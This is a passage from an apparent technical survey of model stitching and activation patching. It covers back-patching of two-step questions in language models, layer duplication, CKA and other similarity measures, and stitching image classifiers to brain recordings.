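| Starting point for task-loss training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
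| Final-feature matching | 51.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, the better starting point raised accuracy from 25.1% to 51.7% without changing either network. The type of connector also mattered, since a linear one reached only 26.1% in the same position. But with SigLIP2 as the sender, a linear connector reached 50.3%, close to the nonlinear connector's 53.8%.

The stitched models also did better than either model with the same connector inserted. At layer 22, the stitched model scored 71.8%, compared with 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2. Mai and colleagues point out that a connector that perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations would leave little room for such gains. Some departure from normal activations may be useful to an engineer who wants to combine two models' strengths.

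All of these joins connect same-numbered layers in two models of equal depth. Mai and colleagues did not join a deep layer to a shallow one, so it is unknown whether final-feature matching would keep the activations close to normal across a large gap in depth.

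## Feeding deep activations into shallow layers of language models

Nearly every join so far used a trained connector, and it is often hard to tell how much the connector contributed to the result. In a transformer language model, researchers can test a join without a connector by putting a deep activation straight into a shallow layer. This is possible because every layer's inputs and outputs are vectors of the same length in much the same format.

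### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, write the update at each layer as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token i after layer l. $A_i^{l}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $F_i^{l}$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Since layers only add to the vector, whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

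A shared format doesn't guarantee that layer 5 can use layer 25's output. The vector's length matters as well as its direction. Layers typically rescale a vector before processing it, but they add their corrections to the unscaled original. If a deep vector is ten times as long as the shallow one it replaces, a correction of the usual size changes its direction only about a tenth as much.

Patching copies an activation from one place in a model's computation to another. Most patching experiments replace the vector of a single token, whereas stitching replaces every activation at the join. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and an experimenter copies the last token's vector from layer 20 into layer 5. The other nine tokens keep their ordinary layer-5 vectors, and the last token can attend to them. If the patch works, it shows that a shallow layer can use one deep vector when the others are normal.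 It doesn't show that the network would work if all ten vectors came from layer 20.

The scoring often differs too. A stitching score averages over a test set for one fixed pair of layers. Patching experiments often try many pairs on each question and count the question as a success if any pair works.

### Back-patching two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from him to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such two-step questions in *Hopping Too Late*. They concentrated on those where a model could answer each step separately but not the two combined. They also removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

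They found that the intermediate answer (Lennon) tends to become readable in the early layers, at the last token of the song's title, and the final answer later, at the end of the prompt. They suspected that the first step sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact that the second step needs.

Back-patching tests this by running the same prompt twice. In the first run, the researchers record one token's vector at a deep layer. In the second, they put that vector into the same token's position at a shallower layer and let the model continue. They did this separately for the last token of the subject (here, "Imagine") and the last token of the prompt.

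| Model | Failed questions | Corrected by patching the subject | Corrected by patching the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages count a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source is deeper than the target, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. The table therefore shows what someone could achieve by choosing the best pair for each question while already knowing the answer. Some corrections may be luck, since disturbing a model hundreds of times will sometimes produce an answer it had nearly given anyway. Every answer that was correct before patching also counted as staying correct, but this required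 only one pair of layers per question to preserve it.

The locations of the successes are more informative. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the end of the prompt worked most often when they moved activations from upper layers into lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But random disturbances might also have more effect in lower layers, because more of the network comes after them. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

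Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added a control that the original experiment lacked. Besides copying a vector from a deep layer into a shallower layer on the same prompt, Serval copied one from a different prompt with a different answer. The model was SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and gets 36% of two-step weekday arithmetic questions right. Serval first searched 78 pairs of layers, then tested the two best further. The table shows how many percentage points the same-prompt patch gained over the control.

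| Test | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

With a fixed pair of layers, the gain is under 9 points, and the better pair changes from run to run. Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second step happens. Another of its results may explain why the effects are small. In one-step weekday questions, replacing the last token's vector before layer 22 had no effect on the answer. Both pairs took their vectors from layers shallower than 22, where the vectors may not yet have contained an answer.

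### Which layers can send and receive

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had already tried a similar repair on the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. They moved vectors between positions as well as layers. For a question about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script, they took the vector at the end of the company's description and put it at the end of "The current CEO of".

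Only 46 questions qualified for the test. Patching gave the right answer to 23 of them (50%), compared with 9 (19.57%) for the unpatched model. Again, success with any pair of layers counted. Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.71% accuracy, but it could write only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps.

The best target layers were 6 to 16, and vectors from most source layers worked there. This resembles the triangle in small ResNets, where shallow receiver layers worked with activations from almost any depth.

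In a second experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector for an entity such as "United States" from an ordinary sentence and put it in place of the x in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. The method worked best when the source and target were both in the early or middle layers. Vectors from late layers worked less well, even when the target was shallow, a limit that the image classifiers did not have.

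Their explanation is that late layers shift toward predicting the next token. After "United States" in a sentence, the next token might be "and" or "has", which doesn't help the model name a city. An image classifier has only one task, so its last block holds exactly what the stitched network needs, whereas a language model's last layers are geared to predicting the next token in the original text, and a patched prompt may require different information.

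### Why a second pass might help

Biran and colleagues explain back-patching by saying that early layers hold facts that later layers lack, so an intermediate result that forms in a late layer has to be sent back to an early layer to retrieve those facts. On this explanation, a layer's depth matters, but shallow layers must also be able to use vectors from deep layers.

Yu and colleagues agree only in part. They found that in Llama 2 7B, layers 7 to 20 turn a name into information about that person, and layers 20 to 31 combine this with the relation in the question. The upper layers therefore hold relevant knowledge too. The model correctly answered 52.3% of 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 42.4% it stopped at the first step, which in this example would mean naming Mozart's mother, and on the remaining 5.3% it made the equivalent of naming Mozart's own spouse.

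They trace the failures to competition between answers. By layer 28, the vector at the word "mother" strongly favors "Maria", the mother's name. When the model uses that vector at the end of the prompt, the last few layers raise the score of "Leopold", the correct answer, but they raise the score of "Maria" more.

Their remedy, back attention, is a trained version of back-patching. The model first runs normally. A small added component then lets one shallow layer attend to the vectors of all higher layers, at every position, and the model runs again. Adding it at layer 6 raised accuracy on two-step questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37–43% in three other models. The comparison is with the original models, so some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question rather than from access to deep vectors.

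An experiment with tiny transformers trained on addition is easier to interpret. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model reached 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8%. Using the same weights twice therefore worked about as well as using two separate layers. However, that single layer was trained to process its own output, while the layers in a back-patched model are not.

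Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that a model works through the steps in layer order. They used questions with up to four steps and looked for the earliest layer at which each intermediate or final answer became readable. If each step waited for the one before, the first intermediate answer should always appear before the final one. In Llama 3 8B it often didn't:

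| Steps in the question | Questions with both answers readable | Final answer readable at an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

The averages don't show this at two steps, where the first intermediate answer appears at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1, which looks like the expected order. At four steps the order reverses, with the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6 on average and the final answer at layer 4.2. In GPT-J, the first intermediate answer comes first on average even at four steps.

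Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many associated facts at once, including some that belong to later steps, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. On this account, back-patching helps by strengthening weak recall in the shallow layers, whether or not a later step has run out of layers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the earliest readable layer is a minimum over many attempts, so a common name, such as a large country's, can turn up early by chance. Filtering out the least relevant outputs narrowed the gap for four-step questions in Llama 3 from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Second, an answer can be readable even if the model doesn't use it. Disrupting the shallow vectors at the end of the prompt strongly affected GPT-J but had much less effect on Llama 3, although Llama 3 has the clearer inversion.

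Even if their account is right, depth still matters, because the account puts recall in shallow layers and selection in deep ones. But it rules out the idea that each reasoning step has its own layers. On all three accounts, a shallow layer can usefully process a vector from a deep layer, which is hard to reconcile with strict layer correspondence, in which each layer can read only the output of the one before.

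### Affine maps between language models

Two separately trained language models don't share a residual stream, so moving activations between them again requires a connector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used direct matching to fit affine maps from the layers of a smaller Vicuna model to those of a larger one, and did the same for a pair of Pythia models. They put the converted vector into a prompt that leads the larger model to repeat a token, then checked whether the output matched the smaller model's next-token prediction. At the best pairs of layers, the two matched about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia.

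Their heatmaps cover many combinations of depth. Early layers of the larger model were the best targets overall, as the stitching triangle would suggest. Pairs along the diagonal also scored consistently higher than their neighbors, as layer correspondence predicts. They patched only one token at a time, so the heatmaps are not a full accuracy matrix.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined whole models from the same family. They trained one affine map in each direction by direct matching, with a penalty that encouraged each map to roughly undo the other. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score, which measures how strongly two sets of activations correlate after a linear transformation of each.

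The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The figure in parentheses is for the intact receiver.

| Smaller and larger model | Relative depths joined | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.50 and 0.33 | 3.99 (3.14) | 4.21 (3.60) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.50 and 0.42 | 3.08 (2.77) | 3.35 (3.07) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.77 and 0.79 | 3.28 (2.36) | 2.73 (2.52) |

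Chen and colleagues say the stitched models perform close to the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, but generous for the others when the smaller model is the sender. A loss of 2.36 is like choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 is like choosing among about 27. The stitched Gemma model also performs worse than the small model alone, which has a loss of 2.52.

They did not report stitches at any other depth and left the effect of layer choice to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the chosen layers fit better than others would. In Pythia, SVCCA paired the middle of the smaller model with a point only a third of the way through the larger one. If SVCCA finds true counterparts, they are not always at the same relative depth.

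The maps also transfer individual features from one model to the other, but some transfer much better than others. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding steering vectors, which change a model's behavior, to the residual stream to make the model answer in a particular language. In Gemma 2 2B, the model's own vector for German produced German answers 81% of the time, and one transferred from the 9B model did so 79% of the time. For Hungarian, the figures were 72% and 6%. Two layers can therefore correspond well for one feature and hardly at all for another, and a single score for the whole layer would not show this difference.

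They found a similar split with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting training from it saved 30% to 50% of the computation at high levels of accuracy.

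### Models that repeat their own layers

Some developers enlarge a language model by copying a run of its layers and inserting the copy after the original. Where the copy begins, a deep layer's output goes straight into a shallower layer, which makes this a backward self-stitch without a connector. Unlike a patch, the stitch affects every token.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model made by duplicating layers 7 to 29 of an 8-billion-parameter model, for a total of 48 layers. If the copy is one continuous block, the output of layer 29 enters a copy of layer 7, which normally receives the output of layer 6. Before any further training, the enlarged model scored about as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

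The developers chose layers that change their input little, as measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors going in and coming out. This makes repetition safer, but small changes add up over many layers. Suppose each layer's output has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its input, and each layer turns the vector in a direction unrelated to the previous turns. After 23 layers, the similarity to the starting vector would be about $0.98^{23} \approx 0.63$, so the copied layer 7 would receive a noticeably different input from its usual one.

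Repeating layers had worked on a smaller scale years earlier. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) duplicated a few individual layers of BERT, an early transformer for language tasks, before fine-tuning it. Many of the enlarged models beat the originals, by about 1 point on a question-answering test and 0.6 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning could have repaired any damage from the duplication, so this is weaker evidence than the untrained Mi:dm model that layers can use deeper activations as they are.

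### Image features in the first layer

A vision-language model typically takes the output of an image network, converts it with a trained connector, and feeds it to a language model's first layer alongside the words. This is the longest possible backward stitch by relative depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention an image-captioning system from 2022 that used an affine map as its connector and needed training data only to learn that map. Many later systems also train the language model itself on images, so their success is weaker evidence that its shallow layers could already use late visual features.

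It is less clear what happens to the image tokens after they enter. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) tested the forward direction in PaliGemma2, a vision-language model, by moving vectors from early layers into the final ones. Moving image vectors barely changed the output, with an average shift of 0.01, while moving text vectors gave a shift of 11.36. The paper concludes that image vectors arrive fully processed and can skip the layers in between. But the output would also stay the same if the final layers no longer read the image tokens.

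In a version with 10 billion parameters, a similar patch improved the predictions, lowering the loss from 12.26 to about 10. If this is the usual next-token loss, 12.26 is about as bad as random guessing among 200,000 tokens, so the model was failing at the test before the patch.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that moving image vectors from later layers of vision-language models into earlier ones raised accuracy without further training. To check whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, the researchers applied the same patches to equivalent questions written as text. In most combinations of model, task and number of layers patched, accuracy rose more for images than for text at more than half of the layer pairs. This comparison is a fairer test than counting any pair that works, although text questions may have had less room to improve if the models already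 answered them better.

The researchers' explanation is that image vectors come to resemble text vectors only in later layers, and patching gives the early layers the text-like version. If so, image vectors are not fully processed when they enter the language model. The results from PaliGemma2 could still fit this account if the useful changes happen in the middle layers and the text vectors have already absorbed the relevant image information before the final layers.

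## What it takes for two layers to correspond

Block 7 of a ResNet-18 can replace block 2 almost perfectly, but few researchers would call the two blocks counterparts. "Correspond" has at least four senses in this literature, and a successful backward stitch satisfies only the weakest.

### Four meanings of correspondence

The weakest form of correspondence is one-way replacement, in which one layer's activations, after passing through a connector, can replace a second layer's activations as input to the rest of the second layer's network. Bansal and colleagues meant this relation when they called one representation "at least as good" as another.

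Mutual replacement requires the stitch to work in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega adopt this stricter sense in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, where the score for a pair of layers is the lower of its two relative accuracies:

$$S(A, B) = \min\left(\frac{\text{acc}(A \to B)}{\text{acc}(B)}, \; \frac{\text{acc}(B \to A)}{\text{acc}(A)}\right)$$

Here acc(A → B) is the stitched accuracy with layer A as sender and layer B as receiver, and acc(B) is the accuracy of B's intact network.

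In a third sense, two layers correspond if they are each other's closest match, meaning that neither scores higher with any other layer. This is independent of whether one layer can replace the other, because a layer's closest match may still be a poor substitute for it, and several layers may replace it perfectly.

The last sense applies to whole networks. Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe (2023), in *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, review comparisons between neural networks and the brain. They distinguish a match between one layer and one brain region from a match between the whole sequence of layers and the sequence of processing in the brain. For two networks, an ordered match pairs early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. Pairing each layer with its closest match doesn't guarantee this order. For example, layer 2 of one network could be closest to layer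 3 of another, while layer 3 of the first is closest to layer 2 of the second.

The self-stitching results of Balogh and Jelasity provide a test case.

| Meaning | Do blocks 7 and 2 correspond? |
|---|---|
| One can replace the other | Yes. Block 7 into block 2 keeps 99% of the accuracy |
| Each can replace the other | No. Block 2 into block 7 keeps 57% |
| Each is the other's closest match | No. By CKA, each block is closest to itself |
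| The sequences match in order | No. An ordered one-to-one match pairs block 7 with block 7 |

The last row follows because the only way to pair eight blocks with eight blocks, one to one and in order, is to pair each block with the one of the same number. If blocks can share partners but must stay in order, block 7 can be paired with block 2, but then blocks 1 to 6 must each be paired with block 1 or 2.

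### Finding a layer's counterpart

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a check for similarity measures. If two networks of the same design are trained from different random starting weights, each layer of one should score as most similar to the layer in the same position in the other.

They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure identified the right layer, excluding the output layer. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

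| Measure | Right layer picked |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation (CCA), average correlation | 1.4% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| CKA without its normalization | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA | 99.3% |

To compute CKA, take the activation tables X and Y of the two layers, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. Then

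$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\| Y^{\top} X \|_F^2}{\| X^{\top} X \|_F \, \| Y^{\top} Y \|_F}$$

where $\| \cdot \|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is the same as the result of taking every pair of inputs, multiplying their dot product in one layer by their dot product in the other, and adding everything up. It is large when inputs that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. The denominator removes the overall scale, without which layers with large activations tend to score highest whatever they are compared with.

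CCA finds directions in the two layers that correlate strongly, and it gives the same result after any invertible linear change to the activations. A direction in which the activations barely vary therefore counts as much as the main one. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variation. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by showing that networks with different starting weights have similar main directions.

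Like CCA, stitching with an affine connector can disregard how much a layer's activations vary in each direction. Suppose a sender layer's activations vary by 10 with the object's class and by 0.1 with the background color. Multiplying the color direction by 100 would change the layer's CKA with other layers, but an ideal affine connector could divide by 100 and leave the stitched accuracy unchanged. Stitching therefore ignores some of the information that helps CKA find the right layer.

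CKA also passes the check in residual networks. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. On average, each layer's closest match in another network was the layer in the same position, both by CKA and by a version of CKA that corrects for similarities among the input images.

### How stitching does on the same test

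Balogh and Jelasity applied this test to stitching, using their ten ResNet-18s and ten vision transformers. A ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and the transformer has 12, so a random guess is right one time in 8 for the ResNet and one time in 12 for the transformer. They scored direct matching in two ways. The structural score is the remaining error between the connector's output and the receiver's normal activations, and the functional score is the accuracy of the stitched network.

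| Measure | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Distance after the best rotation | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Task-loss stitching | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, functional | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, structural | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 96.11% | 34.81% |

In the ResNets, task-loss stitching finds the right block just over a third of the time, almost three times as often as guessing. In the transformers it does little better than guessing. The two direct-matching scores use the same connectors, so the gap between 66.39% and 92.50% comes entirely from measuring accuracy in one case and the remaining error in the other. When several blocks can produce activations good enough for the right answer, the remaining error can still distinguish them even though accuracy can't.

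They also ran the test within a single network, where each layer's closest match should be itself. Task-loss stitching passed for 51 of 80 ResNet blocks (63.75%) and 29 of 120 transformer blocks (24.17%), while every other measure passed every time.

Balogh and Jelasity blame these failures on out-of-distribution activations. Saturation probably contributes too. In their ResNet-18 matrix, stitching from block 8 to any of the eight blocks gives 100% relative accuracy after rounding. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of ten images, or 0.1 percentage points, can decide which block counts as most similar. A mismatch decided by so few images is poor evidence that a block is really more similar to another block than to itself.

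The transformer results are harder to interpret, because even CKA picks the wrong block about two times in three. Neighboring blocks may be too similar to single one out, or separately trained transformers may divide the work differently among their blocks. In Kornblith and colleagues' test of 12 successive steps in the encoders of separately trained Transformers, however, every measure did clearly better than guessing.

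Another test by Balogh and Jelasity suggests that many of the errors are near misses. They pooled the blocks of all ten networks and took as a reference the block whose linear probe classified images most accurately. Then they checked whether blocks with less accurate probes were also less similar to the reference. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, the rank correlation between the gap in probe accuracy and the dissimilarity to the reference was 0.92 for the functional score of direct matching and 0.87 for CKA.

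Functional direct matching found the exact counterpart of a transformer block only 11.85% of the time, but it ranked blocks in nearly the right order of distance from the reference. Probe accuracy usually rises with depth in image classifiers, but the two are not the same. A measure can thus recover much of the order of a network's layers without identifying which layer matches which.

### Keeping the lower of the two scores

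The triangle of high accuracies that Hernandez and colleagues found is a poor guide to which layers correspond if one considers stitches in only one direction, but it is more informative when combined with the results of the reverse stitches. The following example is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose A and B are separately trained networks with four layers each. A stitch keeps 98% of the receiver's accuracy if the receiver layer is no deeper than the sender layer, and 50% otherwise. With A as the sender, the matrix is:

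| Sender | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A2 | 98 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| A3 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| A4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Stitches from B into A follow the same rule. A3 into B1 keeps 98%, but B1 into A3 keeps only 50%, so the two-way score for A3 and B1 is 50. Doing this for every pair gives:

| Layer | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
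| A2 | 50 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| A3 | 50 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| A4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 98 |

Layer i of A can drive layer j of B when j ≤ i, and the reverse stitch works when i ≤ j. Stitching therefore works in both directions only when i = j, which is the diagonal of the matrix of layer pairs. This two-way matrix looks like the one that Hernandez and colleagues expected to find before their experiment.

We can recover the order of the layers from the one-way matrix. A1 can drive one layer of B, A2 two, A3 three and A4 all four, so counting the high scores in each row would put A's layers in order even if the rows were shuffled and unlabeled. Counting them in each column would do the same for B, because B1 works with four senders and B4 with only one. High accuracy between distant layers is therefore compatible with a strict order of depth, and in this example it reveals that order.

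The counts rank layers by how widely their activations can be used for the task, which tends to increase with depth in an image classifier but need not in other networks. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' patching experiments with GPT-J, for example, vectors from late layers were harder to reuse, so such counts would put some late layers before middle ones.

The method also fails if forward stitches succeed. If every cell in both one-way matrices were 98, every two-way score would also be 98, and the scores would not show which layers correspond or in what order. Nonlinear connectors like Traft's bring results closer to this case. The two-way score is therefore useful only if the connector is weak enough to fail on some joins.

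Real ResNets fall between the two extremes. In Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitching matrix, the forward stitch is never more accurate than the backward one, so the two-way score equals the forward score. Of the 28 pairs of different blocks, 11 have a two-way score of at least 95%, and the blocks in each of these pairs are at most two positions apart, so the high scores form a band around the diagonal. Blocks 1 to 6 each score highest with themselves, while blocks 7 and 8 tie at 100%. On these figures, the two-way score would identify layers better than one-way stitching, though the margins are sometimes a single percentage point.

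When networks differ in length, some layers may also have no counterpart. If two layers can replace each other only at exactly the same relative depth, layer i of a four-layer network can match layer j of a six-layer network only if i/4 = j/6. This pairs layer 2 with layer 3 and layer 4 with layer 6, but leaves layers 1 and 3 of the shorter network without a counterpart, even though the two sequences still line up in order.

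A two-way score can also be low because one connector was badly trained, even if the layers match, since the score keeps the worse of the two results. This is a real risk at shallow joins in large models.

### Mutual replacement is not sameness

Two layers can replace each other and still hold different information about the image. For example, one layer could keep only the class and the background color, while another keeps only the class and the object's position. Each might work perfectly in the other's network, because neither network needs the extra detail to classify the image.

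Almudévar and Ortega measured how often this happens by comparing the two-way accuracy score with a stricter one, based on how well each layer's activations can be reconstructed from the other's:

$$R(A \to B) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error in reconstructing } B}{\text{variance of } B}$$

They again kept the lower value from the two directions. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the share of layer pairs with a relative accuracy above 0.95 approached 100%. But many pairs with low reconstruction scores also had high relative accuracy.

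This helps explain why CKA is better than stitching at finding counterparts. Among fully connected networks, CKA was closely related to a reconstruction score that allowed only rotations and an overall change of scale ($R^2$ = 0.937). CKA therefore reflects much of the information in two layers, but it may be low because they differ in details that neither network uses.

### Driving an image classifier with brain recordings

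Neuroscientists have long compared the layers of image classifiers with the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that supports object recognition. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas including V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Many studies found that the two matched in order, with V1 resembling early layers and IT resembling late ones. Most of them relied on correlations between brain activity and a network's activations.

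Sexton and Love (2022) argued in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* that if a brain area corresponds to a layer, recordings from that area should be able to replace the layer's activations and still lead the network to the right answer. This test amounts to stitching with the brain as the sender, and they proposed it because they thought correlation was not enough to show correspondence.

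The receiver was VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Direct matching fits a separate linear map for each brain area and layer, from the recordings to the activations that the same images normally produce in that layer. Each map was fitted on seven-eighths of the images and tested on the rest, and this was repeated until every image had been used for testing.

Two of the datasets were brain scans of people looking at photographs, one with 1,916 images from 958 classes and the other with 1,200 images from 150 classes. The third came from electrodes in V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of 64 objects. VGG-16 had no suitable labels for many of those objects, so Sexton and Love compared its outputs when driven by the recordings with its outputs for the images.

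Every brain area worked best with late layers, including V1 in the human scans. All areas in those scans gave accuracy above chance, whereas ordinary classifiers trained directly on the scans did no better than guessing, probably because there were so few images per class. The network's training on a large set of photographs evidently helped it make use of the recordings.

When Sexton and Love applied a standard correlation method to the same macaque data, they found the traditional pattern, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT. They concluded that most activity in early areas reflects simple properties of the image, but that a smaller part carries information about the object's category, and this part drives the network to the right answer.

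### Feedback or noisy recordings

Sexton and Love suggest that IT sends category information back to early areas through long-range connections. To test this, they divided the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond steps and asked whether past activity in one area helped predict later activity in the other. At first, V4's overall firing predicted IT's, as expected if signals travel up the visual stream, but IT's ability to drive VGG-16 predicted V4's. Later, each area predicted the other on both measures.

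The timing supports their account, but prediction of this kind cannot rule out a third source that affects both areas at different times. The macaque data also do not include V1. Sexton and Love call V4 early relative to IT, but it is in the middle of the stream. The claim about feedback to V1 therefore rests on the human scans, which are too slow to separate the first wave of activity from feedback.

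Another possible explanation is that the recordings were too coarse for early layers. Those layers hold fine detail across the whole image, which a brain scan or a few hundred electrodes may not capture. The recordings could still capture coarser information about the object, which could be enough for a late layer. V1 would then work best with late layers even if its neurons did much the same job as an early layer.

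Sexton and Love anticipated this objection and gave several answers:

- Recordings too poor to drive an early layer can't support a claim that the area corresponds to that layer.
- The linear map treats each unit in the network as a separate regression, so early layers are not at a disadvantage merely because they have more units.
- Random noise added to early layers mostly shrank on its way through the network.
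- When they replaced the brain recordings with 1,200 numbers summarizing the pixels of each image, the earliest layers worked best.

The pixel test is good evidence that the method can identify an early match when the data are good enough. But pixel summaries contain no recording noise, so the test doesn't show that the available V1 data were good enough. If the V1 recordings are too poor to support a match with an early layer, they are also too poor to rule one out.

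The triangle in small ResNets does not resolve this question. It suggests that a sender resembling an early layer should do well only with early receivers, and one resembling a late layer should do well with all of them, but V1 did best with late receivers. However, the triangle came from connectors trained on the task, whereas Sexton and Love mainly used direct matching, which has to recover a layer's details. They also trained maps on the correct labels and found a similar pattern at lower accuracy. With so few images, those maps may have overfitted, especially in early layers, where they had far more weights to learn.

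Their experiment also tests replacement in only one direction, since nobody can feed VGG-16's activations into V1 and see whether the rest of the brain still recognizes the object. The correlation method they compared it with works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from the network. Some of the disagreement between the two methods could come from this difference in direction rather than from the distinction between task-relevant and other activity.

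### Later evidence from the brain

No published paper appears to answer Sexton and Love directly. Later studies that compare activations without replacing any still tend to find that layers and brain regions match in order. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) tried several ways of estimating CKA from limited recordings, and every one matched V1 with early layers and IT with late ones. In *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex*, early layers of AlexNet best accounted for scans of early visual areas. These results don't contradict Sexton and Love, who found the same pattern with a correlation method.

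The order has exceptions even by such measures. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matched each small region of the visual cortex to the most similar layer in several models. The expected order appeared overall, but high-level areas matched layers 10 and 11 better than the final layer, 12. The final layer of SAM, a model trained to outline objects, matched early visual cortex. A layer's closest match may depend more on the task the model was trained for than on the layer's position.

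*Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the order of layers in 29 trained networks matched the order of visual areas in the brain. Networks with higher scores tended to be worse at recognizing images.

In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model needs an ordered series of layers to predict brain activity. They trained networks directly on brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One network predicted activity in areas V1 to V4 from a single series of layers. Another had a separate branch for each area, so the V4 branch did not have to build on what the V1 branch computed.

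The single-series and branched networks predicted brain activity about equally well in V1 to V3, and the branched network was more accurate for 68% of the locations in V4. Only the single-series network learned representations that needed more processing steps for later areas. A network can therefore predict brain activity accurately without its layers matching brain areas in order, and finding such a match is not enough to show that the brain computes its representations in the same sequence.

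## Whether claims that similarity follows depth are meaningful

Researchers often say that trained networks are similar at similar depths. A skeptic can use the stitching results to argue that such claims are empty:

1. If a layer of one network stitches successfully to a layer of another, the two layers are similar.
2. A single layer can stitch successfully to layers at many depths.
3. That layer is therefore similar to layers at many depths.
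4. A claim that similarity follows depth requires each layer to have a closest counterpart at about its own depth.
5. Since layers have no such counterparts, claims of this kind are empty.

### Whether a working stitch shows similarity

The weakest step in the argument is inferring similarity from a working stitch, because the stitch shows only that the receiver can use the sender's activations.

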